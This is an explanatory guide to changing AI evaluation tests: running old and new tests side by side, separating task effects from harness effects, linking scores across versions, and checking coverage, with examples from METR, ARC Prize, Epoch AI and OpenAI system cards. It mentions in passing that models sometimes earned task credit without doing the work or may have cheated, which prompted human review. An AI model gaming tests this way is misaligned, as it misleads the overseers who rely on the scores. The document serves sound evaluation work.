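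The margin determines how many model versions the company needs. The mammography researchers calculated that they needed 112 pairs of readings from cases with cancer. They expected cancer in 30% of cases, so they needed 373 cases in total. If only 15% of a company's model versions had real failures, it would need nearly 750 versions by the same calculation.

When reviewers have judged only the flagged versions, a ratio is more practical. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* sets a minimum for the new test's sensitivity divided by the old one's. But both kinds of margin let failures that only the new test catches offset failures that only the old test catches. In the example, the ratio is 1.17, so the new test looks better than the old one even though it misses nine confirmed failures that the old one caught.

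A company that wants to preserve coverage therefore needs a separate limit on failures that only the old test finds. If the new test catches all of 29 independent failures found by the old one, the company can be 95% confident that the new test misses less than about 10% of such failures. Lowering that bound to 5% requires 59 failures with no misses. For the most severe kinds of failure, the company might decide to keep the old test as well after one confirmed miss.

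### METR's Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced the set of tasks behind its time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in Time Horizon 1.0, added 73 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could get credit without doing the work. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 were unchanged from the earlier version.

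The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and used estimated times for the others.

METR re-estimated scores for 14 of the 33 models that had a score on the old version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools. These are sensible reasons, but no model from before 2023 has a score on the new tasks, so the two versions can't be compared on those earlier models.

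Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. One exception was a version of GPT-4 whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes (interval 4.0 to 16.1) to 3.6 minutes. The overall agreement is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the intervals are wide and allow for a completely new set of tasks, while the old and new tests share most of their tasks.

The trend is steeper in the new version because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days according to the old version and every 131 days according to the new one, which is equivalent to growing 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

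The GPT-4 estimates may have moved so much because difficulty for AI models doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can produce a large change in its time horizon.

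Most of the gap between METR's old doubling time of seven months and the new figure of 89 days comes from measuring a more recent period, not from the new tasks. The old version already showed a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019, and the new tasks shortened the 109 days to 89. Some readers still took the faster trend as news about AI. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* called it the most relevant part of the update and contrasted it with the seven-month figure.

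Changing the tasks had more effect than some quite drastic changes to the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas switching from the old test to the new one shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%.

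A further change followed in March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software had penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve too flat. A strong model fails few of the tasks, so there is little data to fix where its curve reaches 50%, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The January figures above predate this correction. Anyone comparing the two versions should recalculate both with the same code, which METR publishes along with the data.

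### Separating the tasks from the software

METR changed its software at the same time as its tasks, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. Either change could therefore affect a model's score. A two-by-two design separates the effects by running the old and new tasks in both the old and new software. METR reported time horizons for all four combinations for three models, in minutes:

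| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching both the tasks and the software raised o3's horizon from 94 to 119 minutes, or 27%. The new tasks raised it by 23% in the old software and by 53% in the new. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling and a halving would cancel out, the increase from the tasks is 37%. The same calculation for the software gives a decrease of 8%. Comparing only the old test with the new one would have hidden that the new tasks raised the horizon while the new software lowered it.

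METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for o3 but not for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell by about 26% because of the tasks and by about the same amount because of the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed, staying between 56 and 59 minutes in every combination of tasks and software. These estimates are rough because METR rounded the figures for the new tasks to whole minutes and all the margins of error are wide. Still, when METR compared scores task by task on the old set, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software.

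### How large can a harness effect be?

The harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning. These are the best scores from each harness, but the model used maximum reasoning effort for the first and a lower setting for the second. With maximum effort in both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At low effort the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%.

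The reasoning setting therefore affected scores a lot in one harness but very little in the other, where every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%. A correction calculated at one setting would have been badly wrong at another.

Journalists then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement, but the older model would probably also have done better with different settings. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public puzzles with its reasoning preserved and long conversations summarised, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

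ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them. Assessors who change tests can do the same. Running both tests with one harness shows the effect of the new tasks, and repeating the runs with another shows how much the scores depend on the harness.

### Keeping a fixed set of questions

A test that regularly adds new questions needs a side-by-side run each time. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of old questions, running a new set, and reporting the two results separately. Replacing old questions changes both the period they cover and their difficulty, so a combined score would mix the effects of these changes with any change in the model.

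FutureBench tests whether a model repeats a false claim from a text it has been given. It has 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs and 1,802 about later events. When the researchers told models to check the text but rely on it over their own knowledge, GPT-5.1 repeated the false claim 32.1 percentage points more often on the older events. On the newer events, the change was −0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Pooling the questions would give an increase of about 16 points, which is far from the result for either set.

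McNemar's test also gives a clear result on the benchmark's older events, where the same instruction made the model o4-mini start repeating the false claim on 976 questions and stop on only 6. The model answered the same questions with and without the instruction, so a difference in the questions cannot explain the imbalance.

### Cost and withdrawn models

Running two tests side by side can take a lot of time and money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one evaluation involves about 1,000 attempts and takes at least one to two weeks, including human review of attempts that may have cheated. It also says METR skips some models because its capacity is limited. The 12 runs of Astra that ARC Prize listed, six in each harness, cost nearly $360,000 in total.

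A company can save money by using the full two-by-two design on only a few models, as METR did, and by judging only the flagged cases. It should include both weak and strong models, and some in between, because METR's results show that the software can affect weak and strong models differently.

Once a provider withdraws a model, testers cannot run it at any price. METR ran two models, o1-preview and an early GPT-4, on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but only in the old software. Lai and Huang could not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their older questions because it was no longer available, so they have results for it only on the newer ones. A company that plans to replace a test should therefore run the new one on models due for withdrawal while they are still available. Models with published weights are useful reference points because anyone can keep a copy.

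If only the grading changes, the new grader can score saved answers without the model, but new tasks need new answers. Lai and Huang advise keeping the questions, prompts, model settings, answers and judges' verdicts from every release, along with exact model versions where possible.

### When the old test is saturated

A parallel run cannot show whether a new test preserves coverage if the old test now gives every system the same result. If all 200 versions pass the old safety test, the company can find out whether the new test flags any of them, but not whether it would catch the failures the old test was designed to find, because there are no flagged cases to check it against. If every version exceeds an old threshold for dangerous abilities, any disagreement will be over a version that only the old test flagged, and reviewers will have to work out whether the old threshold was too low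 or the new test is missing something.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. When a test is this close to saturation, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's record. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the estimate, and there were too few long tasks to correct it.

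METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The strongest models have no reliable old result to compare with the new one. Weaker models can still get meaningful scores on both versions, but a parallel run cannot check whether the relation between those scores also holds for stronger models. It also cannot reveal failures that both tests miss. In the example, these would be among the 138 versions that neither test flagged, and finding them requires other methods.

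## How can results from the old and the new test be put on one scale?

An assessor can estimate which score on the new test corresponds to a given score on the old one if the tests share some tasks or if some systems have taken both. Measurement specialists call this linking. It lets a company continue a trend or convert a pass mark after it changes tests, but only if both tests measure the same thing.

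### Shared tasks and shared systems

Shared tasks can link two tests even if no system has taken both. Suppose an old model solved 60% of the shared tasks before it was withdrawn, and a new model solves 80%. An assessor can use that difference to measure how far apart the two models are and to estimate how the old model would have done on tasks written after its withdrawal. The 102 tasks that METR left unchanged in Time Horizon 1.1 could serve as the shared tasks.

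This only works if the shared tasks are equally hard in both tests. If their answers have leaked onto the internet in the meantime, newer models will do better on them and seem to have improved more than they have. What surrounds a task in the test can also change how hard it is. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American schoolchildren know, appeared to show a steep fall in reading ability among 9- and 17-year-olds since 1984. Many of the questions were the same, but their order, the timing and the other subjects in the booklets had changed. In 1988 researchers gave the old and new booklets to comparable groups of pupils and found that these changes accounted for much of the fall.

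Two tests with no tasks in common can be linked through systems that have taken both, but each system must be exactly the same in both tests. A shared model name doesn't guarantee this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came from an early version about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while others came from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. An assessor who took the old test's score from one version and the new test's score from the other would convert between the two scales incorrectly.

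### The item response formula

Educational testers developed a formula for comparing students who had taken different exams. It gives the probability *p* that a system solves a task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the system's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The slope *a* sets how quickly that chance rises as ability increases.

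Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, treating each as a single task. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but over a narrower range of ability.

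Rearranging the formula gives a simple way to convert scores:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.20 for 90%. A system has the same ability *θ* whichever test it takes, so its log-odds on the new test are a straight-line function of its log-odds on the old one. The scores of two systems that have taken both tests are enough to draw the line.

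### Converting a pass mark

Suppose a company required 85% on its old test, and two models have taken both tests.

| | Old test | Log-odds | New test | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1.39 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Model B | 90% | 2.20 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Pass mark | 85% | 1.73 | about 38% | −0.48 |

On the old test, the pass mark is 43% of the way from A to B in log-odds. The same fraction of the way from −0.85 to 0 is −0.48, or a score of about 38%.

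Drawing the line through the plain percentages would give 40%, which is close. But that line would also convert an old score of 60% to an impossible −10% on the new test, while the log-odds line converts it to 13%.

The company shouldn't put much trust in the 38%. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so the perfect fit can't be used to judge the error. If model A had scored 35% on the new test instead of 30%, the line would have fitted just as well and the pass mark would have been 41%. Some of the uncertainty comes from luck on individual tasks, which the company can estimate from the length of the tests. With 100 independent tasks in each test, the 95% interval for the new pass mark runs from roughly 27% to 51%. Even this wide interval assumes that the relation is a straight line, which the company can't check with only two models.

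A third model can test a line drawn through the scores of two others. Suppose the line predicts that a model with 70% on the old test will get about 20% on the new one. If the model gets 35%, either it scored unusually well by chance or the line is wrong. With ten or more models, a company can see how widely the scores scatter around the line. It can also leave out each model in turn and check how well a line fitted to the others predicts its score. The models should include some on each side of the pass mark and come from several developers, since models from one developer may share the same strengths.

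If the company has to set a pass mark before it has more models, it can choose the cautious end of the interval. That is 51% for a test where a high score means safe behaviour, and 27% for a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score triggers extra safeguards.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to dozens of benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. More than four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. The method can still compare an early model with a recent one that took none of the same tests, because models in between share some tests with each. A computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the known scores.

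The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. For example, adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values have no margin of error by definition, and the margins for the other models describe the uncertainty in their positions relative to these two.

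A single ability number predicts scores fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' data, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Someone who linked these two benchmarks using only Claude models would get a different conversion from someone who used only Gemini models, and neither would notice a problem.

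The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a model's score can change when new results for other models arrive, because the calculation estimates everything together. A company that ties a safeguard to a particular index value should therefore save the data and code behind that value, or the threshold may shift unintentionally.

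Trends on the joined scale need similar care. Ho and colleagues found that the abilities of leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. The acceleration they found is more believable than that figure suggests, because METR's time horizons, measured on a different set of tasks, also suggested faster growth in 2024.

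### Few anchors for the strongest models

A test measures a model poorly if the model passes or fails nearly everything. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be placed on the index. Such scores are hard to get for the strongest models, because they have saturated the older benchmarks and few other results link the newest ones to the rest. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most models had scored close to zero on them.

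In Epoch AI's study of cyberattack skills, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview looked similar on benchmarks close to saturation, but two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain even with that many benchmarks.

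Faulty tasks also distort the top of the scale, because the formula assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60–70% of its software flaws allow the attack the task requires. Epoch AI therefore counted 65% as full marks, so a raw score of 52% became 80%. It also checked the choice of 65% and found that it made little difference. OpenAI had rebuilt the setup of one of its own hacking tests between models, so Epoch AI treated the results from before and after as separate tests.

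Linking is also less reliable for a new model that is stronger than all the anchors. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), Zhang, Dorner and Hardt studied the closely related problem of predicting a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a small selection of the questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods worked well for models that resembled earlier ones. For models more accurate than any seen before, no existing method consistently did better than the average score on a random sample of questions. Their own method did, but only modestly.

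This matters for pass marks for dangerous abilities, because the model that comes close to such a mark is often the strongest yet. An assessor with a limited budget can still run a random sample of the new test's tasks and report the plain average with its margin of error. That avoids relying on how older models behaved, though it doesn't link the new test to the old scale.

### FrontierMath: rescoring old runs

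Linking is easiest when the new test is a corrected version of the old one, because most of the tasks remain. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the mathematics problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's June update corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems.

| Problems | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
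|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Left unchanged | 172 | 31 | 203 |
| New version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Tier 4 lost 14% of its problems, compared with less than 2% for the easier tiers.

If a problem has been removed from the test, the assessor can delete it from the saved results of old runs and recalculate the average. If only the grading was wrong, regrading the saved answers is enough. If the wording of the problem was wrong, the model has to attempt the corrected problem.

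Epoch AI had to do both kinds of repair in January 2026, when it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI regraded the saved answers to one. The other had a faulty description, so Epoch AI reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two settings of GPT-5.2 solved it. Skipping the weaker models saved money at little risk, because few of them were likely to solve it.

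Corrections like these can raise a score without any change in the model. A model that solved 10 of the 50 old Tier 4 problems, all of them among the 31 that Epoch AI left unchanged, would score 20% on the old version but 32% on the unchanged problems. If a newer model scored 35% on the new version, comparing that with the old 20% would suggest a gain of 15 points, although the two models may be almost equally good. Actual scores rose across the board, while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts on the update.

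The fairest comparison between an old model and a new one uses only the unchanged problems. Those problems may be easier than the rest or cover different areas of mathematics, so the comparison shows which model is better but not how much of the full test either can solve. Outsiders can't make this comparison because it requires results for each problem, and nearly all the problems are private. Epoch AI has published new scores for only some earlier models.

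### One index, many versions

Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of several tests and does not link scores between versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 in August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 51 on version 4.3 in September. By then, the company had removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that leading models had saturated, and added harder tests.

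New tests change some models' scores more than others, so subtracting 12 points from every old score would not make the two versions comparable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2 and 6 points ahead on version 4.3, released a few days later. Version 4.3 introduced Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a weight of 10%, and AutomationBench-AA, with a weight of 5%. Astra led Sol by 19.2 points on the first and about 9 on the second, so these two tests account for about 2.4 points of its 6-point lead.

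Artificial Analysis had held back updates to its Intelligence Index to keep it stable while companies launched major models, then decided it could wait no longer. Its version history shows that by November it had dropped, replaced or revised every test that was in the index in January. A purchasing rule such as "at least 50 on the Intelligence Index" is therefore ambiguous without a version number. To convert the rule from one version to another, the buyer would need models with scores on both, ideally several with scores near 50.

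### When a copy of a test gives lower scores

A new test can be harder than the original even when researchers closely follow the process used to build the original. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test for image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new set of test photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built by imitating the original process. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original ones, though their ranking hardly changed.

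Recht and colleagues suspected that scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, even though they had tried to match the two sets. They had shown each photograph to several paid workers, recorded how many agreed that it fitted its label, and chosen new photographs with similar levels of agreement. Years of tuning models to the original photographs could also have inflated the old scores, but the ranking was evidence against this, since models tuned more heavily to the old set should have fallen further.

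In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in this matching. When only a few workers judge each photograph, some unclear photographs get high agreement by chance. The candidate pool for the new set contained more unclear photographs than the original set did, so more of them got into the new set this way. After collecting more judgements and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues explained all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

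The same thing could easily happen with AI evaluations. A developer may choose new tasks that matched the old ones in difficulty over a few test runs, but some of those tasks will have looked easier or harder than they are by chance. Running the chosen tasks again reveals this error, because the same luck is unlikely to recur.

### Why agreement does not prove coverage

Developers of a new benchmark often defend it by showing that it ranks models in nearly the same order as an established one. Perlitz and colleagues call this practice benchmark agreement testing, and they examined it across more than 40 benchmarks in *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* (2024). They found that the result depends heavily on the choice of models, reference benchmark and agreement measure. Almost any two tests will rank a mixture of very weak and very strong models similarly, but the same tests can appear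 to disagree when the models are closely matched.

A new test can miss a serious failure that the old test caught, even when a properly measured correlation between the two is high. Suppose 50 chatbots take an old safety test and a new one. The old test ranks one chatbot last because that chatbot gives in to persistent users. The new test has no persistent users and ranks the same chatbot 25th. If the other 49 keep the same order, the rank correlation between the tests is still 0.97, which would please most developers.

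Linking has the same weakness. The hypothetical bank from earlier could give both of its tests to ten previous chatbots and find that results on single messages predict leaks in long conversations very accurately. But if none of the ten had become more likely to leak when a user kept asking, the linking formula would convert the updated chatbot's 0.1% failure rate on single messages into a reassuringly low rate for conversations, when the true rate was 15%. Adding more chatbots like the first ten would narrow the margin of error, but the conversion would be just as wrong for the updated chatbot.

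## How do you check that the new test asks about everything the old one did?

An assessor can find many gaps before running either test by drawing up a coverage matrix, a table with a column for each test. It has a row for each risk, task, language and group of users that the old test covered, and for each decision it informed. Each cell records how many tasks a test has for that row and how good they are. For the hypothetical bank, a row for persistent customers would have shown the gap, because the new test has no tasks in that row.

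### Building the rows

Some of the rows come from the old test's stated purpose, but people often come to rely on a test for things its designers never mentioned. The assessor should also sort the old tasks by topic, language and type of user, and review the failures the test has found over the years. A failure that the old test caught by accident should get its own row. The assessor can find the decisions that depend on the test by searching company policies, contracts and regulations for its name, and by asking the people who receive the results how they use them.

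If every row comes from the old test, you can't find gaps that both tests share. Customer complaints, incident reports and regulators' lists of risks can supply the missing rows.

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Pharmacists wrote the 400 questions in the old test. A language model wrote the 2,500 in the new one, and pharmacists checked some of them.

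| What the old test served | Old test | New test | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses for adults | 190 questions | 1,200, one in ten checked | Releasing a new version |
| Doses for children | 70 questions | 600, all checked | Letting parents use it without a pharmacist |
| Dangerous combinations of medicines | 120, including 15 from real complaints | 700, one in ten checked | Releasing a new version |
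| A medicine that has since left the market | 20 questions | Dropped on purpose | None |
| Questions in Spanish (also counted above) | 80 questions | 0 | Offering the chatbot in Spanish |

The new test is six times as long as the old one, but it has no questions in Spanish. If the chain offers a new version in Spanish only when that version answers 95% of the Spanish questions correctly, the chain can no longer apply that rule. The easiest solution is to keep using the 80 old Spanish questions until someone writes new ones.

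The chain has also dropped the questions about a medicine that nobody sells any more. For a deliberate omission like this, the matrix should record who made the decision, when and why, and what would reverse it, such as the medicine going back on sale. Without that note, a later reviewer can't tell whether the questions were left out on purpose or by mistake.

The new test can miss a combination of categories even when the matrix has no empty cells. If the chain added 300 Spanish questions about adult doses, the rows for Spanish and for children's doses would both have plenty of questions, but the test would still have none from Spanish-speaking parents about children's doses. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten topics, five languages and four groups of users make 200 combinations. The assessor can add rows only for combinations that have caused failures before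 or could cause serious harm.

### Sorting 194,955 questions with a language model

Sorting tasks by hand takes a long time when a test has thousands of them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match the tasks in six existing benchmarks to a list drawn from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The list has 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and 9 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. An assessor could use the same method to fill in the columns for an old test and a new one.

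Five of the benchmarks appear often in developers' public reports: MMLU, BBQ, Big-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. Prandi and colleagues added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer benchmark would match the list better.

To choose a judge, they drew a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled the sample by hand, and three language models labelled the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labelled all 194,955 questions, and could give a question more than one label.

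| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
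| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide enough evidence for the risk assessment the EU requires. That is a fair conclusion about these six benchmarks, but the zeros don't cover everything developers test. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biology test that their own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also publish results from specialised tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, includes results for hacking challenges, laboratory troubleshooting and AI research tasks.

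Prandi and colleagues point out two problems that make the large counts less informative than they look. Of the questions under hallucination, 88,648 come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question could count as a hallucination. Most of the questions under images and other media contain only text, such as a written description of a diagram.

Another count looks like a labelling error. The judge labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination, and the same number as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities in harmful ways. Prandi and colleagues took the second count to mean that harmful use is a high priority in the benchmark. But the benchmark consists of difficult questions from experts, so the judge probably attached both labels to the same questions by default.

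The collection's size is also misleading. It includes 115,700 MMLU questions, but developers score models on only about 14,000. The larger number matches MMLU's full public download, which includes almost 100,000 training questions from other sources. If the researchers used that download, about half of their 194,955 questions are not part of any test that developers report.

The hand-labelled sample also could not show how well the judge recognises rare topics. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, a sample of 597 would most likely contain none. Prandi and colleagues argue that the finding of zero questions on some topics would hold even if the judge made many labelling errors, which is plausible for exam questions. An assessor who sorts tasks this way can check an empty cell by writing a few tasks that belong in it and seeing whether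 the judge labels them correctly. People should read a random sample of the tasks in the other cells.

### Risks that nobody has listed

A coverage matrix can only have rows for risks someone has thought of. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it.

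| Kind of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | A fixed list of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards | 170 |
| Expected but not yet understood | Software that keeps altering prompts until one gets through | 33 |
| Documented in other research but rarely treated as a safety risk | Situations unlike those in the training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Groups of models interacting, to see what problems arise | 2 |

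The sorting is rough because each benchmark went into a single group, but the imbalance is too large for a few doubtful cases to matter. It affects replacements in particular, because a fixed list of prompts that replaces improvising testers may cover every risk they ever reported and still find nothing new. The matrix should therefore have a row for open-ended searching, measured in hours of testing because the number of tasks would mean little.

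Yu and colleagues recommend that developers state which risks a benchmark leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 do this. They also recommend that developers invest in open-ended methods, including automated searches and ways for outsiders to submit failures they have found, and that they treat well-known problems in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems where they could cause harm.

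The review also found that 143 of the benchmarks (68%) use isolated, single-turn exchanges. A company that replaces a test of long conversations with a published benchmark is therefore quite likely to stop testing long conversations, even if the benchmark covers many topics. AIR 2024, one such benchmark, compared three earlier ones with a list of risks based on regulations and company policies, and found that the most comprehensive covered 71% of the detailed categories. AIR 2024 itself covers more topics, but only in single exchanges.

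### OpenAI's switch to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI has published enough about one replacement for readers to trace its coverage from report to report. For years it used a test set it called the Standard evaluation to check whether its models refused requests for hateful, sexual or otherwise disallowed content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) introduced a harder set, Production Benchmarks, made up of longer conversations modelled on real use. Scores on both are the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policies.

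The old set left little room to measure improvement. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs, scored a perfect 1.000 in six of its eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI described its performance as equal to that of o3, an earlier model. On the new set, ChatGPT agent beat o3 in all 11 categories, by as much as 14.5 percentage points in the threatening hate category.

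OpenAI reported results on both sets twice more in August, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The gpt-oss models scored within one or two points of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, on the old set, but tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on the new one. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reported results only on the new set.

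The categories continued to change after that. The table shows how many separate scores OpenAI gave for some of the topics.

| Topic | Standard set, July 2025 | Production Benchmarks, July 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Graphic violence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mental health and emotional reliance | 0 | 0 | 2 | Moved to another test | In another test |
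| All topics | 8 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 8 |

The most important change is that the March report, on GPT-5.4 Thinking, has no personal data category and doesn't explain why. The updated GPT-5 model scored 0.908 in that category in October, so the test was still finding failures. OpenAI may have moved the personal data cases to another category or test, but a reader who relied on the score can't tell.

OpenAI documented some other changes better. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) explains that "gore" is a new name for the same violence test and that harassment is now part of the hate category. Without the note about gore, a reader might have concluded that OpenAI had dropped one test and added another.

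Merging categories still loses information. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 in the combined harassment and hate category, down from its predecessor's 0.904. The drop was not statistically significant, but if it was real, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether harassment or hate caused it. The old Standard set had the same problem. OpenAI explained in a footnote that the set's single score for hate also included threatening harassment and extremist propaganda.

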